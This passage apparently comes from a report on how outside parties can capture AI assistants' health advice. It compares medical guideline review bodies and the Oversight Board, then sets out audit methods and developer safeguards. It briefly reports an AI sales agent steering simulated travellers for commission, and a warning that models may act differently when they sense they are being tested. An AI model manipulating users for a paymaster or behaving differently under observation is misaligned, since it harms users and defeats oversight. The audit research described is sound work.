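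The Connecticut Attorney General's Office found that the society had told doctors with other views on chronic Lyme disease that the panel was full, and had later enlarged the panel. The Office also found that the society had cited another association's guideline as support for its own, although it knew that the two panels shared several authors, including their chairmen.

The two sides settled on April 30, 2008, according to *Lyme treatment accord ends antitrust probe* (2008). In its statement, *Agreement ends investigation* (2008), the society stresses that Blumenthal filed no complaint, no court made findings and the society paid no fine. The guideline stayed in force, but the society agreed to a single review by a new panel "in an effort to clear the air".

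Blumenthal and the society jointly chose Howard Brody, a medical ethicist who had written a book about doctors and the drug industry, to screen applicants for conflicts of interest. Lantos, Charini and colleagues (2010) write in *Final Report of the Lyme Disease Review Panel* that the eight members took public submissions for 180 days and received about 150. In July 2009 they held an all-day hearing, streamed live, with two patients and 16 physicians or researchers. Each member studied one section of the guideline, and all eight studied the section on lingering symptoms.

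Under the settlement terms described in Connecticut Attorney General Richard Blumenthal's press release, a recommendation could stand only if at least 75% of the panel supported it. The panel had eight members, so a recommendation needed six votes, and three dissenting members could have forced a revision. In April 2010 the panel upheld every recommendation, all but one by 8–0 and the other by 7–1.

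The panel relied on randomised trials of long courses of antibiotics, which had found little benefit and serious harms, including blood clots and infections from intravenous lines. Opponents of the guideline had submitted many reports of patients who improved on long treatment. The panel replied that such reports have no comparison group, and that some of the patients may never have had Lyme disease.

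The panel split evenly on one sentence in the guideline's summary, which called for a laboratory test to confirm Lyme disease that has spread beyond the skin. Some members thought the sentence could mislead doctors in areas with many infected ticks, where a classic complication such as facial paralysis might be enough for a diagnosis without a test. A formal recommendation with an even split would have failed the 75% rule, but the panel classed this sentence as part of the summary. It suggested clearer wording for a future edition and required no change.

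### Two readings of the verdict

*IDSA vindicated after unfair Blumenthal attack*, an editorial in the Connecticut newspaper The Day, concluded that the society was right, and that the attorney general was wrong and had needlessly politicised the issue. Infection Control Today's *Review panel upholds Lyme disease treatment guidelines* reported that the society still considered his accusations unfounded. On this view, an elected lawyer made scientists spend two years re-examining a sound guideline because its opponents had lobbied him.

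Johnson and Stricker argue instead that bias compromised the review at several stages. They openly take one side in the dispute. Both sit on the boards of a patient group and of the main association of doctors who favour longer treatment, and both testified to the panel. But the society also had a stake in the result. It paid for the review and published the report in its own journal. Its staff helped with the literature search and joined the call that settled the list of speakers. Critics also complained that the panel had not followed the agreed voting procedure.

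These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Blumenthal investigated how the society wrote the guideline, while the review panel judged whether the evidence supported it. A group that shuts out dissenters can still reach the right conclusion, and the trials supported this group's main one. When the society rewrote the guideline in 2020 with neurologists and rheumatologists, it again advised against further antibiotics. The review panel probably left the advice alone because it was correct, so we can't tell from this case whether such a review would have corrected bad advice. The case also doesn't show that the society chose its original panel fairly.

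### The World Health Organization's review committee

The WHO had written standards for guidelines from 2003, but nobody enforced them. In 2007 researchers reported in *The Lancet* that it based its recommendations mainly on expert opinion and seldom on systematic reviews. That year the WHO set up a Guidelines Review Committee of its own staff and outside advisers, which examines each guideline as a plan and again before publication. The committee can approve a document, approve it on conditions or withhold approval (Porgo, Ferri and Norris, 2018, *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines*).

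Sinclair, Isba and colleagues (2013), in *World Health Organization Guideline Development*, compared ten guidelines that the committee had approved with ten older ones from the same departments on similar topics. At least two assessors scored each guideline with AGREE II, a standard checklist of 23 items in six groups. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

| What the checklist covers | Before the committee | After | Change in points |
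|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 62.2 | 80.4 | +18.2 |
| Involvement of those affected | 49.8 | 61.2 | +11.4 |
| Rigour of development | 30.7 | 68.3 | +37.6 |
| Clarity | 60.9 | 78.2 | +17.3 |
| Ease of putting into practice | 49.1 | 61.6 | +12.5 |
| Editorial independence | 20.9 | 73.6 | +52.7 |

The two weakest areas improved most. Editorial independence covers how a guideline's authors declare and manage conflicts of interest, including the funder's. Seven of the ten pairs improved substantially on nearly every item, but the other three improved little or got worse.

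These scores measure how a guideline's authors worked and what they reported, not whether they gave good advice. A department could gain many points by adding a methods section and a list of declared interests, and several did add the methods section. The assessors also knew which guidelines were new. The organisation might have improved without the committee, since its directors had just read in *The Lancet* that their guidelines were poor. *Appraisal of WHO Guidelines in Maternal Health* also found high scores among the most recent of four guidelines from 2007 to 2011, but those scores could likewise reflect a general improvement rather than the committee's work.

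Three further documents, two that bypassed the committee and one that had a formal waiver, allow a rough comparison. All three scored about as badly as the old guidelines. This suggests that the committee's review helped, although departments that avoid review are probably also less careful about their methods.

Sinclair and colleagues also interviewed 20 senior staff. One director called the process a "monstrous bureaucracy". Others had feared the "guideline police" but came to value the help. The committee's representatives said that some groups avoided review by calling a guideline a policy brief or a meeting report. AI developers would face the same problem if they required outside review of changes to a behaviour specification but not to a system prompt or a grading rubric, because staff in a hurry could make the change in one of those instead.

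### How NICE divides the work

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body that advises the National Health Service, separates the people who review the evidence from those who make recommendations. For a guideline, NICE first consults on which questions to ask. A technical team then searches for and analyses the evidence. A committee of clinicians, other professionals and lay members discusses the team's findings and writes the recommendations. Drug companies, patient groups and professional bodies can comment on the draft, and NICE publishes their comments with its replies.

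For a new drug, the manufacturer submits its own evidence and NICE has an academic group criticise it before the committee meets. The manufacturer can appeal if it thinks NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable given the evidence. An appeal panel can send the decision back to the committee but can't make a new one.

A specialist who likes a drug therefore can't decide which trials the committee sees. If she sits on the committee, she can still influence how it weighs them, so NICE also needs rules on recusal. The division helps outsiders only if they can inspect the analysis. In 2006 NICE restricted several drugs for Alzheimer's disease to patients in the moderate stage, partly because of a calculation of costs and benefits. Eisai, which sold one of the drugs, received a copy of the calculation that it could read but not run with different assumptions.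 The Court of Appeal ruled in 2008 that this was unfair. NICE then released a working copy but kept the restriction, which it relaxed in 2011 after a new review of the evidence.

The company that won this access had money for lawyers and a product to sell. Open consultation also favors those with money and a commercial interest. A drug company can assign staff to write a hundred pages of comments on a draft, while patients who might suffer a rare side effect may not know the draft exists.

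### The US Preventive Services Task Force

The US Preventive Services Task Force has 16 volunteer members, who judge whether screening tests and other preventive services do more good than harm to people without symptoms. If they give a service an A or a B, most insurers must cover it free of charge. The task force divides the work much as NICE does. A federal agency, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, contracts research centres to review the evidence. The members then vote on a grade and publish a draft for comment. By law, members should be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure.

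Some Christian-owned businesses in Texas objected to paying for HIV-prevention drugs, which the task force had graded A. They argued that its members held too much power for people the president had not nominated and the Senate had not confirmed. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (June 2025), the Supreme Court rejected the argument 6–3. It reasoned that the health secretary supervises the members closely enough, because he can dismiss them at will and review and block their recommendations before they take effect. The ruling preserved free coverage, but on the grounds that the members have little independence from the secretary.

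Kennedy's department cancelled the task force's next meeting, in July 2025. Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026) lists two more meetings that did not take place on schedule, one because of a government shutdown. In May 2026 Kennedy dismissed two of the task force's leaders, and in September he appointed eight new members. Four of them received waivers to keep financial conflicts of interest, according to The Cancer Letter's *Four of eight new USPSTF members allowed to keep financial conflicts* (2026).

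On November 19 and 20, 2026, the task force considered recommendations for the first time since March 2025. The previous members had drafted all of them, on cervical cancer screening, unhealthy alcohol use and depression around childbirth. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), by AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, praises the task force for asking rigorous questions and the agency for streaming much of the meeting live.

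Some members told the *Washington Post* that officials in Kennedy's department had edited the cervical cancer recommendation and removed references to race and ethnicity. When the members asked whether the text could go back to the public for comment, officials answered that the changes were only editorial. Readers can't check this because the department has not published the two versions side by side.

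On the second day, three experts chosen by the agency's staff spoke in favour of wider screening. All three disclosed advisory work for drug companies, and nobody had prepared a systematic review of their recommendations. The department maintains the talks do not affect which topics the task force takes up or what it decides.

AcademyHealth reports that all 16 members now serve under conflict waivers, whereas officials used to ask candidates to sell the investments concerned. The agency's director said the agency would publish members' non-financial conflicts but not their financial ones, because the forms are confidential. Some members still had to recuse themselves. *Kennedy & crew's chaos, conflicts of interest, mixed messages* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that conflicts of interest kept three new members out of the cervical cancer discussion.

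There is a democratic case for the secretary's control, because the task force's grades decide what insurers must pay for and voters can't remove its members. But a secretary who disagrees with a grade can block it openly and give reasons. If officials instead change the text after the experts have finished, the public reads the government's words under the experts' name. Even a careful evidence review can't prevent this, because it ends before the officials make their changes.

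### Meta's Oversight Board

The nearest equivalent in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which reviews how Meta moderates Facebook and Instagram. Meta chose the first co-chairs. Meta and the co-chairs then chose the first members, who began taking cases in 2020. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a particular post should stay up, unless doing so would break the law. On general policy, the board can only make recommendations, and Meta must respond to them publicly.

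Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and can't take back its contributions. The board says Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. The trust protects members against punishment for a single unwelcome ruling, but only until the money runs out. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop after that.

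Carozza, the board's co-chair, says in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the latest contribution gives the board security through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports the amount as $13 million, less than a tenth of the earlier $150 million. Carozza also wants to share the board's experience with AI developers. They may well learn from it, but the board also has its own reasons to look for new partners, since its only funder is losing interest.

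The board's best-known work on health concerns the pandemic rules. In *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, Clegg (2022) asked whether Meta should keep removing false claims about masks, vaccines and similar subjects, or instead label them or show them to fewer people. The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* answered in April 2023. Because Meta insisted that it could run only one policy worldwide, the board advised it to keep removing claims likely to contribute directly to imminent and significant physical harm for as long as the WHO's global emergency lasted. The board also told Meta to reassess each type of claim on its list, prepare for the end of the emergency, and report government requests to remove posts.

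The WHO ended the emergency about two weeks later, so the main recommendation expired almost at once. In June Meta dropped the rules in the United States and other countries that no longer had a national emergency, as Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries* reports. Meta had earlier told the board that it couldn't vary the policy by country. It was already considering looser rules when it asked for advice, and the review took nine months, so the board may have delayed the change more than it shaped it. Still, Meta published its request and its response at the time, whereas the White House's complaints to Facebook about vaccine posts came out later, largely through a lawsuit.

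MediaPost reports that the board made over 300 policy recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta carried out about 75% of them. That figure gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a new policy, and it includes changes Meta might have made anyway. Meta can also avoid the board on large questions. In January 2025 it announced the end of professional fact-checking in the United States without consulting the board first.

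Meta is testing user-written notes on misleading posts as a replacement for fact-checkers in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board considers the notes insufficient on their own and wants Meta to keep fact-checking alongside them. In October the Oversight Board (2026) issued a further statement on elections. Its members are still willing to criticise the company that pays for them, but they can't make it change a policy.

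### Who appoints and pays the reviewers?

None of these bodies is fully independent, because in each case an organisation with an interest in the result pays for the review, chooses the reviewers or does both.

| Reviewers | Who chooses them | Who pays for the work | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyme review panel | Open applications, with an ombudsman agreed by both sides | The society under review | Uphold recommendations or require a revision |
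| WHO Guidelines Review Committee | The WHO | The WHO | Refuse to approve a guideline |
| NICE appeal panel | NICE | NICE | Send a decision back |
| Evidence centres for the US task force | A federal health agency | The same agency | Supply the evidence, but not the grade |
| Meta's Oversight Board | At first Meta, now mainly the board and its trustees | Meta, through a trust | Decide on single posts and advise on policy |

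Somebody has to pay for independent review, and often the only candidate is the organisation under review, which can threaten the reviewers' independence. The Lyme settlement limited this problem fairly well because the society paid but could not choose the ombudsman alone. Meta's trust limits it well for a few years at a time. Public money doesn't solve the problem if one official can replace the members, as the American task force shows.

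The evidence that review works is limited. In 2006, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* found no experiments comparing different sets of rules for writing guidelines. The best measurement here, the WHO evaluation, had no proper control group. A better test would randomly assign draft guidelines to outside review or the usual process, then have assessors who don't know which is which compare the final recommendations with the evidence. Large guideline bodies publish enough documents to run this test, and an AI developer that revises its health rubrics every few months could run it faster.

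Until somebody runs such a test, we have only hints from these cases. Reviewers changed what an organisation did when it needed their approval, as WHO departments did to publish, or had to obey them, as Meta did on individual posts. The British court obtained the Alzheimer's calculation because NICE had to obey its order. Timing also seems to matter. The WHO committee saw plans before anyone had written a recommendation, when they were still easy to change, whereas the Lyme panel could only judge a finished document that it had no mandate to rewrite. Reviewers also need to see the underlying material. Eisai could not test NICE's calculation because it could not run its copy, and an outside reviewer of an AI health rule would have a similar problem if they could see the published specification but not the rubric.

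## How can outsiders detect undue influence on an assistant's answers?

Outsiders rarely see a developer's private rubrics, but anyone can question an assistant and compare its answers. Suppose a researcher suspects that commercial interests have softened what an assistant says about a sleep supplement. She could ask the same question with and without an advertisement in the prompt, or before and after the developer changed its advertising policy. She could compare the answers with those of other companies' assistants, or with the developer's own published rules. These four comparisons detect different things, and none can show who asked for a change.

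### With and without a cue

The cleanest audit changes only one thing in the prompt. If the answers then differ by more than chance, that change caused the difference. Omar's team used this design to study drug advertisements. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether models favour the companies that made them, and warns against ranking models by the results. The changed text can also be political. An auditor could ask a model about autism twice, once with the CDC's vaccine page from before the November 2025 edit in the prompt and once with the edited page.

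*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) adapts the design to measure how far sales commissions steer customers of an AI travel agent. One language model, instructed to maximise commission, plays the agent and writes a message recommending a holiday package. A second model plays the traveller and rates the package for fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a change in the package's perceived value, capped at 5% of the traveller's budget, and determines whether the traveller accepts. The same traveller then considers the same package described in a template that gives only the price, the commission rate and any extras. The study measures steering as the difference in acceptance between the agent's message and the template.

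With one model as the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points across 143 pairs. In 12 pairs the traveller accepted only after the sales message, and in one pair only after the template. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time. With another model as the traveller, five pairs changed, all in the agent's favour. Chance would produce five changes in the same direction 6.25% of the time, so this result missed the usual 5% threshold. A larger sample of 270 pairs met the threshold, with eight changes in the agent's favour and none against.

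It is less clear that the commission caused the effect. The template is shorter and plainer than the sales message, so some of the 7.69 points could come from livelier prose. A fairer test would compare the commission-seeking agent with one told to serve the traveller. Liu also kept the recommended package the same in both versions, so the figure doesn't measure steering through the choice of package. That would be a serious gap in health, where auditors usually want to know about the choice of drug. The pairs came only from close decisions, where a small push can change the outcome, and Liu does not present the result as evidence about real customers.

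A cue test misses any influence that affects answers both with and without the cue. If a supplement maker's articles have already shaped the training data, the model may favour its product with or without the advertisement. The auditor also supplies the cue, so a positive result shows that advertising could sway the model, but not that anyone is using it to do so.

### Before and after a change

An auditor can test the product people actually use by asking an assistant the same questions before and after a known event, such as the April 2026 change to OpenAI's advertising rules. This can also reveal changes that the developer never announced. But someone has to collect the earlier answers before the developer retires the old model. If the influence began before those answers were collected, the two sets may look the same.

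The developer may also have released a new model in the same month. Outsiders can partly separate the two effects by adding questions that the policy change should not affect, such as ones about prescription drugs, which are not on OpenAI's list of permitted health categories. Suppose the assistant's product recommendations rise from 20% to 29% on supplement questions and from 20% to 26% on prescription drug questions. A general change in the model could explain six of the nine percentage points, and the advertising policy might explain the other three. This assumes that, without the policy change, recommendations would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

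Auditors should save an answer's links and booking options as well as its text. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026) describes two chatbots that both advise seeing a clinician, but one also puts a booking with an affiliated clinic one click away. An audit of the wording alone would score them the same. The paper also cites a study of AI search in which sound medical advice appeared with links to illegal online pharmacies. Wójcik is affiliated with LUX MED, a private company in Warsaw, but the point is easy to check by following the links.

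### One developer against the others

Comparing answers from different developers' models helps an auditor decide where to look. Anthropic tested models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios and scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed a particular value. In over 70,000 of them, some models favoured the value and others opposed it. These scenarios had 5 to 13 times the usual rate of specification violations, which Anthropic treats as a sign of gaps or contradictions in the rules.

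The developer whose answers stand out is not necessarily the one under undue influence. If four assistants repeated the CDC's new text on autism and a fifth contradicted it, the fifth would be right. Comparing assistants' answers also misses any influence that all the developers share, which is a real risk given how closely the five models in Sato's study agreed.

An auditor who asks each assistant only once could also easily mistake chance variation for a difference between companies' policies. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that the top commercial recommendation changed across six identical runs for four of six prompts. It was just as unstable through the API as in the consumer interface.

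*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) compared the mental health advice of 41 models from eight developers. The researchers wrote 19 cases, each in three versions, one from a clinician, one from a relative and one from the person concerned. They followed each version with one of five questions, either an open question about what to recommend or a question about medicines, therapy, procedures or apps. Every model answered every combination three times, producing 35,055 answers. A separate run of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the audited models, extracted the treatments each answer named and whether it recommended them. Where two human coders agreed, its classification matched theirs 95.5% of the time.

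Experts often disagree about treatment, so the team set no correct answers and instead had 29 of the models also rate long lists of options for the same cases. Depending on the model, 3% to 14% of recommendations were for options the same model had rated as poor first choices. Much of this had an innocent explanation. For example, nearly all the answers that mentioned antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder presented them as an addition when another treatment had not worked well enough. Still, a product that a model keeps recommending but rates poorly would deserve a closer look.

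Some of the patterns favor particular commercial products. When asked for apps, the models recommended Headspace and Calm in all 19 cases, including a case of ordinary stress where treatment was probably unnecessary. Where answers named the antidepressant sertraline, they used the brand name Zoloft 35% of the time for patients and 17% for clinicians. Flathers and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects marketing or the words that models use with lay people. The models may also recommend popular apps because those apps appear more often in training data, as brand-name drugs probably do.

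Differences between the three voices are also hard to interpret. On the open question about binge-eating disorder, models recommended the drug lisdexamfetamine in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. But the clinicians' versions of the cases always named the diagnosis, while most of the patients' versions described only symptoms. The audit used the API, without the system prompts, memory and web search that consumer products often add. The audit is most useful as a baseline, because others can put the same questions to later models and see what has changed.

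### Answers against the developer's own rules

Outsiders can check an assistant's answers against the developer's published behaviour specification, a standard the developer has already accepted. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic audit of this kind. It divided documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements, used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each, and collected answers from 16 models. Its main measure, three-way consistency, is the share of a company's answers that its own model rates as complying with its own rules. A developer should find this test easy to pass. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

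The Google score is the hardest to interpret because Ahmed and colleagues used rules written in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models. The low score may show only that the models didn't follow rules Google no longer uses.

A good answer can be marked as a violation because the rule is badly worded. One OpenAI statement required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judging models marked several answers as violations because they explained how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording. A low score on a health rule could therefore mean that the assistant gave better advice than the rule allowed.

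OpenAI published its own version of this audit in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each prompt has a short rubric that a researcher checked. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, which may have inflated its own score, though the rubrics should limit this. Some of the improvement over older models is expected, because OpenAI changed the Spec after training those models. The test averages fewer than three prompts per clause, far too few to detect a change in a model's answers about one supplement.

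Another successor, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), examines the rules without testing any model. The researchers split the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model search for pairs of equal rank that no answer could satisfy together. The language model reported 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, an assistant must leave a user's text unchanged except where asked, but must also produce code that runs. If a user asks it only to add comments to code that contains an error, it has to break one of the rules, so an ordinary compliance audit would record a violation whatever it did.

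Checking whether answers follow the rules can't show whether a rule has been captured. If a brewer had persuaded a developer to drop cancer from its guidance on alcohol, a model that never mentioned cancer would still comply with that guidance. Chan adds that developers are unlikely to publish an objectionable aim, such as a secret loyalty, and that pressure to report high scores could lead them to write vaguer rules.

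### How many answers does an audit need?

In the drug advertisement experiment, the share of answers choosing the advertised drug rose from 35% to 47.6%. To plan an audit that could detect such a shift, researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. The number of answers needed in each group is approximately

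n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the 5% threshold and 0.84 for the 80% power. For 35% and 47.6%, this gives 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2494) ÷ 0.0159, or about 236, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 240. Telling 35% from 40% takes about 1,470 answers per group. A shift of a single point, from 35% to 36%, would take about 36,000, so an audit could easily miss each step in a series of small changes.

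These figures assume that each answer adds independent information. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of how models choose between physicians, found that three of the models it tested gave their most common answer 92% to 99% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly. Asking such a model the same question a hundred times therefore adds little information beyond the first answer.

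Statisticians correct for the correlation between answers to the same case by dividing the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per case and ρ is the correlation. Suppose an auditor asks about 24 cases ten times each and the correlation is 0.8. The 240 answers count as about 29 independent ones (240 ÷ 8.2). When answers vary a lot between runs, repeats help measure how often the model gives a particular answer to that case, but they can't show what it would say about other patients. Writing more cases is usually a better use of money.

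Comparing each case with itself also helps, because differences between cases cancel out. Liu detected a gap of 7.69 percentage points with 143 pairs. Detecting the same gap between two separate groups, starting from 35%, would take about 630 answers per group. Because the 143 pairs came from only 88 scenarios, Liu also ran a test that treated all pairs from the same scenario as one unit. An auditor who tests many questions separately also needs to correct for the number of tests, since 100 questions with no real shift would still produce about five false alarms at the 5% significance level.

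### Why a shift does not prove capture

If an audit with enough cases finds that an assistant recommends a supplement more often than it did last year, the cause may not be undue influence. The developer may have released a new model for unrelated reasons, or the evidence on the supplement may have changed. Flathers and colleagues also cite research in which a model's recommendations for depression shifted even though its weights and prompt stayed the same.

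Wójcik and colleagues argue that outsiders can observe an assistant's citations and links but can't separate the effects of its training data from those of later training without the developer's help. A company's articles in the training data could produce the same answer as a later reward for naming specific products. Differences between companies don't identify the cause, because the companies differ in many ways at once.

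Auditors also need a neutral baseline to call a shift harmful, and people disagree about that baseline on questions such as how much alcohol is safe. Even bare facts may not be neutral. In Liu's simulation, one traveller model rated the fit of packages described in the plain template at 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the other rated it at 0.01. Auditors can reduce the problem by having independent experts set a range of reasonable answers before anyone sees the results, though people may then dispute the choice of experts.

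An audit that finds nothing doesn't clear the developer. It may have used too few test cases, or tested the API when the influence was in the consumer app. Chan also warns that models are becoming more aware of their situation, which could make their normal behaviour harder to observe in a test.

Of the four conditions for capture, outsiders can establish the shift from answers alone, and also the loss to users if people agree on a baseline. Public records often show who stood to gain. Evidence of how that party influenced the rule is almost always inside the company.

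### What access would close the gap

Dated model versions would help most with the timing of a change in answers. If a developer kept old versions available, an auditor could put the same questions to the old and new models on the same day, with web search off, and rule out changes in web pages as the cause of any difference. Only five of the 41 models in *Curbside Chatbots* offered a dated version, and developers could update some of the others without notice. Xie and colleagues point out that outsiders also don't know which edition of a specification a developer used to train a given model.

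A dated history of system prompts would let auditors check whether a change in an assistant's answers began with a new instruction. Chan attributes the antisemitic comments that Grok made in July 2025 to an unauthorised change to its system prompt. A company could publish one prompt and run another, so Chan suggests hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer running the model supplies cryptographic proof that the published prompt is the one in use. Auditors would need similar histories for grading rubrics and search settings, since a change to either could alter the answers even if the prompt stayed the same.

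An auditor could not tell from any of these histories why the developer made a change. To find out, the auditor needs a record of who asked for it, what evidence they supplied, who approved it and what interests those people had. Suppose two developers soften the same warning about a supplement, and their assistants' answers shift by the same amount. One developer's record shows that its medical staff had read a new trial, while the other's shows a request from the advertising department. Only the second record would suggest capture, and the auditor would still have to show that users were worse off.

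Staff could leave a phone call out of the record, so auditors would also need to interview them and compare the record with internal messages. Even that could miss cultural capture, which can happen without anyone making a request.

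## Which safeguards could AI developers adopt, and what would they cost?

Developers, unlike auditors, can create records of who asked for a rule change, and they can also make undue influence less likely. Medicine has tried most of the possible safeguards in some form, and AI developers already have parts of several in place.

### A register of interests

Everyone who writes or approves a developer's health rules could declare their fees, grants, shares and other relevant interests from the past three years. The developer would publish these declarations by topic. It would announce this policy before recruiting anyone, because disclosure worked best when people could still refuse the money. It could also use the declarations to assign work, so that a cardiologist paid by a statin maker might write criteria on asthma but not on statins.

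More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped OpenAI build the test described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The company also chose an advisory council, many of whose members it had already consulted informally, according to its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The announcement lists six researchers and clinicians with their affiliations. One co-founded a company that makes digital games for mental health. Researchers often start companies, but this interest would matter if the council discussed which apps ChatGPT should recommend. The announcement contains nothing about pay or how OpenAI handles such interests. The company could borrow from its terms for outside safety teams. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

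A drug company could get round the register by paying an expert's university or a charity she runs, so the register would need to cover those payments too. Checking the entries would be cheap. One person spending an hour on each of HealthBench's 262 physicians could check them all against public payment records in less than seven working weeks. However, the American payment register would not cover HealthBench's physicians in other countries.

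The risk to the experts is more serious. People who write rules about vaccines could receive threats once their names are public, and some would refuse the work. A developer could publish only the interests and topics and let an outside body hold the names, but then the public couldn't check the entries.

### Keeping sales away from the rules

OpenAI separates advertising from answers, and it could extend that separation to its staff. Employees who write health rules or choose between model versions would not see advertising revenue by topic, and their bonuses would not depend on it. Sales staff could still report factual errors, but only in writing and on the record. The same limits would apply to staff who negotiate government contracts. If an agency wanted different behaviour, the developer would build it a separate version and leave the public assistant unchanged.

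The evidence from medicine for this is indirect because it concerns FDA committee members with ties to a single company rather than employees. Newspapers have long tried to keep advertising staff out of the newsroom, with uneven success.

Staff who can't see revenue could still get round the separation by picking the version of the model that keeps people chatting longest, since longer chats give the company more chances to show advertisements. Restricting what junior staff may see also wouldn't affect decisions made by the chief executive, who sits above both departments. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* recounts, for example, how Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced an erotic mode for ChatGPT in October 2025 without warning his employees. He had also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

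The separation would probably cost little in lost advertising. If OpenAI earned a tenth of its $1 billion a year in advertising revenue from conversations about health, and the separation reduced that tenth by 5%, the company would lose $5 million a year. Both percentages are guesses, but the company could afford the loss even if they were much higher. Separate government versions would cost more, because the developer would have to test and update each one.

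### A public log of changes and requests

OpenAI already has the beginnings of a log in the Model Spec's dated editions and changelog. Mowshowitz used them to establish that the October 2026 edition left the company's red-line principles unchanged. He also quotes an entry recording that a rule on controlling side effects became a "user-level principle", which users can override. The entry gives no reason for the change. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the reorganisation as a whole, but not in enough detail for an outsider to learn why a particular sentence changed.

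A fuller log would also include the other histories that auditors need and outside requests, including those the developer refused. An entry might show that on March 3 the developer raised from 5 to 8 the points an answer on alcohol earns for mentioning breast cancer, because of a new systematic review. It would list the people who approved the change, and note that a brewers' association had asked in February to have the criterion removed and that the developer had refused. NICE similarly publishes comments on a draft guideline with its replies. Since 2010, Google has published figures on government requests to remove content.

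Research on public consultations gives some idea of what a log would collect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantive comments on 40 American government consultations about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The team found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone. A developer could reasonably require anyone who wants a health rule changed to submit evidence for publication. But the study measured the evidence commenters supplied, not their influence, and couldn't cover private lobbying.

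Published reasons can also become a formality. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which, about two thirds of the time, agencies cited public comments without changing the binding text. The study's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court. A developer's lawyers might likewise write the reasons for a change after somebody else has made it.

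A minister can avoid the log by telephoning. Staff can avoid it by making a change in a document it doesn't cover, as some WHO departments did when they renamed their guidelines. Publishing rubrics also carries a risk, because drug companies could write web pages to match the criteria. Delaying publication by three months would reduce that risk, but auditors would also have to wait.

### A standard of evidence fixed in advance

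A developer could write down, before any dispute, what evidence would change an answer. For example, the assistant might state that a drug causes a harm only if a systematic review rates the evidence as at least moderately certain. If the evidence is weaker, it would say that the harm is possible. It would also give the size of the risk where researchers have measured it. The developer would review the answer within a week of a new official statement, but the statement alone would not change how the assistant describes the research.

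GRADE could supply the ratings such a rule would need, though it is less clear that using it makes recommendations more accurate. Developers' published specifications mostly contain general commitments to truthfulness and objectivity, without such thresholds.

A fixed standard makes it harder to invent a medical reason after a call from a minister. Interested parties would try to meet the standard instead, for instance by paying for a systematic review that leaves out inconvenient trials. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) models a related problem in government agencies that use AI. In the model, the law clearly allows some actions, clearly forbids others and leaves the rest contested, and a review procedure passes or flags each action. If the procedure is stable and standardised, a later government can learn which contested actions pass and pursue its aims through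 those. Once the threat of detection deters blatant violations, increasing auditability and standardisation together can make abuse easier.

Peterson does not oppose audits, and a developer is not a ministry. But a health secretary who knows that an assistant accepts any systematic review could commission one designed to favor the policy the secretary wants. To guard against this, the developer's staff would have to judge the quality of each review, which brings back some of the discretion the standard was meant to remove.

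New reviews are slow and expensive. Borah and colleagues found in 2017 that systematic reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. Language models can now speed up searches, and a developer could mostly rely on reviews by bodies such as Cochrane. A high threshold for evidence can still be dangerous when a harm is new. One of the first published warnings that thalidomide caused birth defects was a short letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961, from an Australian obstetrician who had seen several cases. Under a standard that excluded such reports, pregnant women would not have received this warning.

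### Several authorities in place of one

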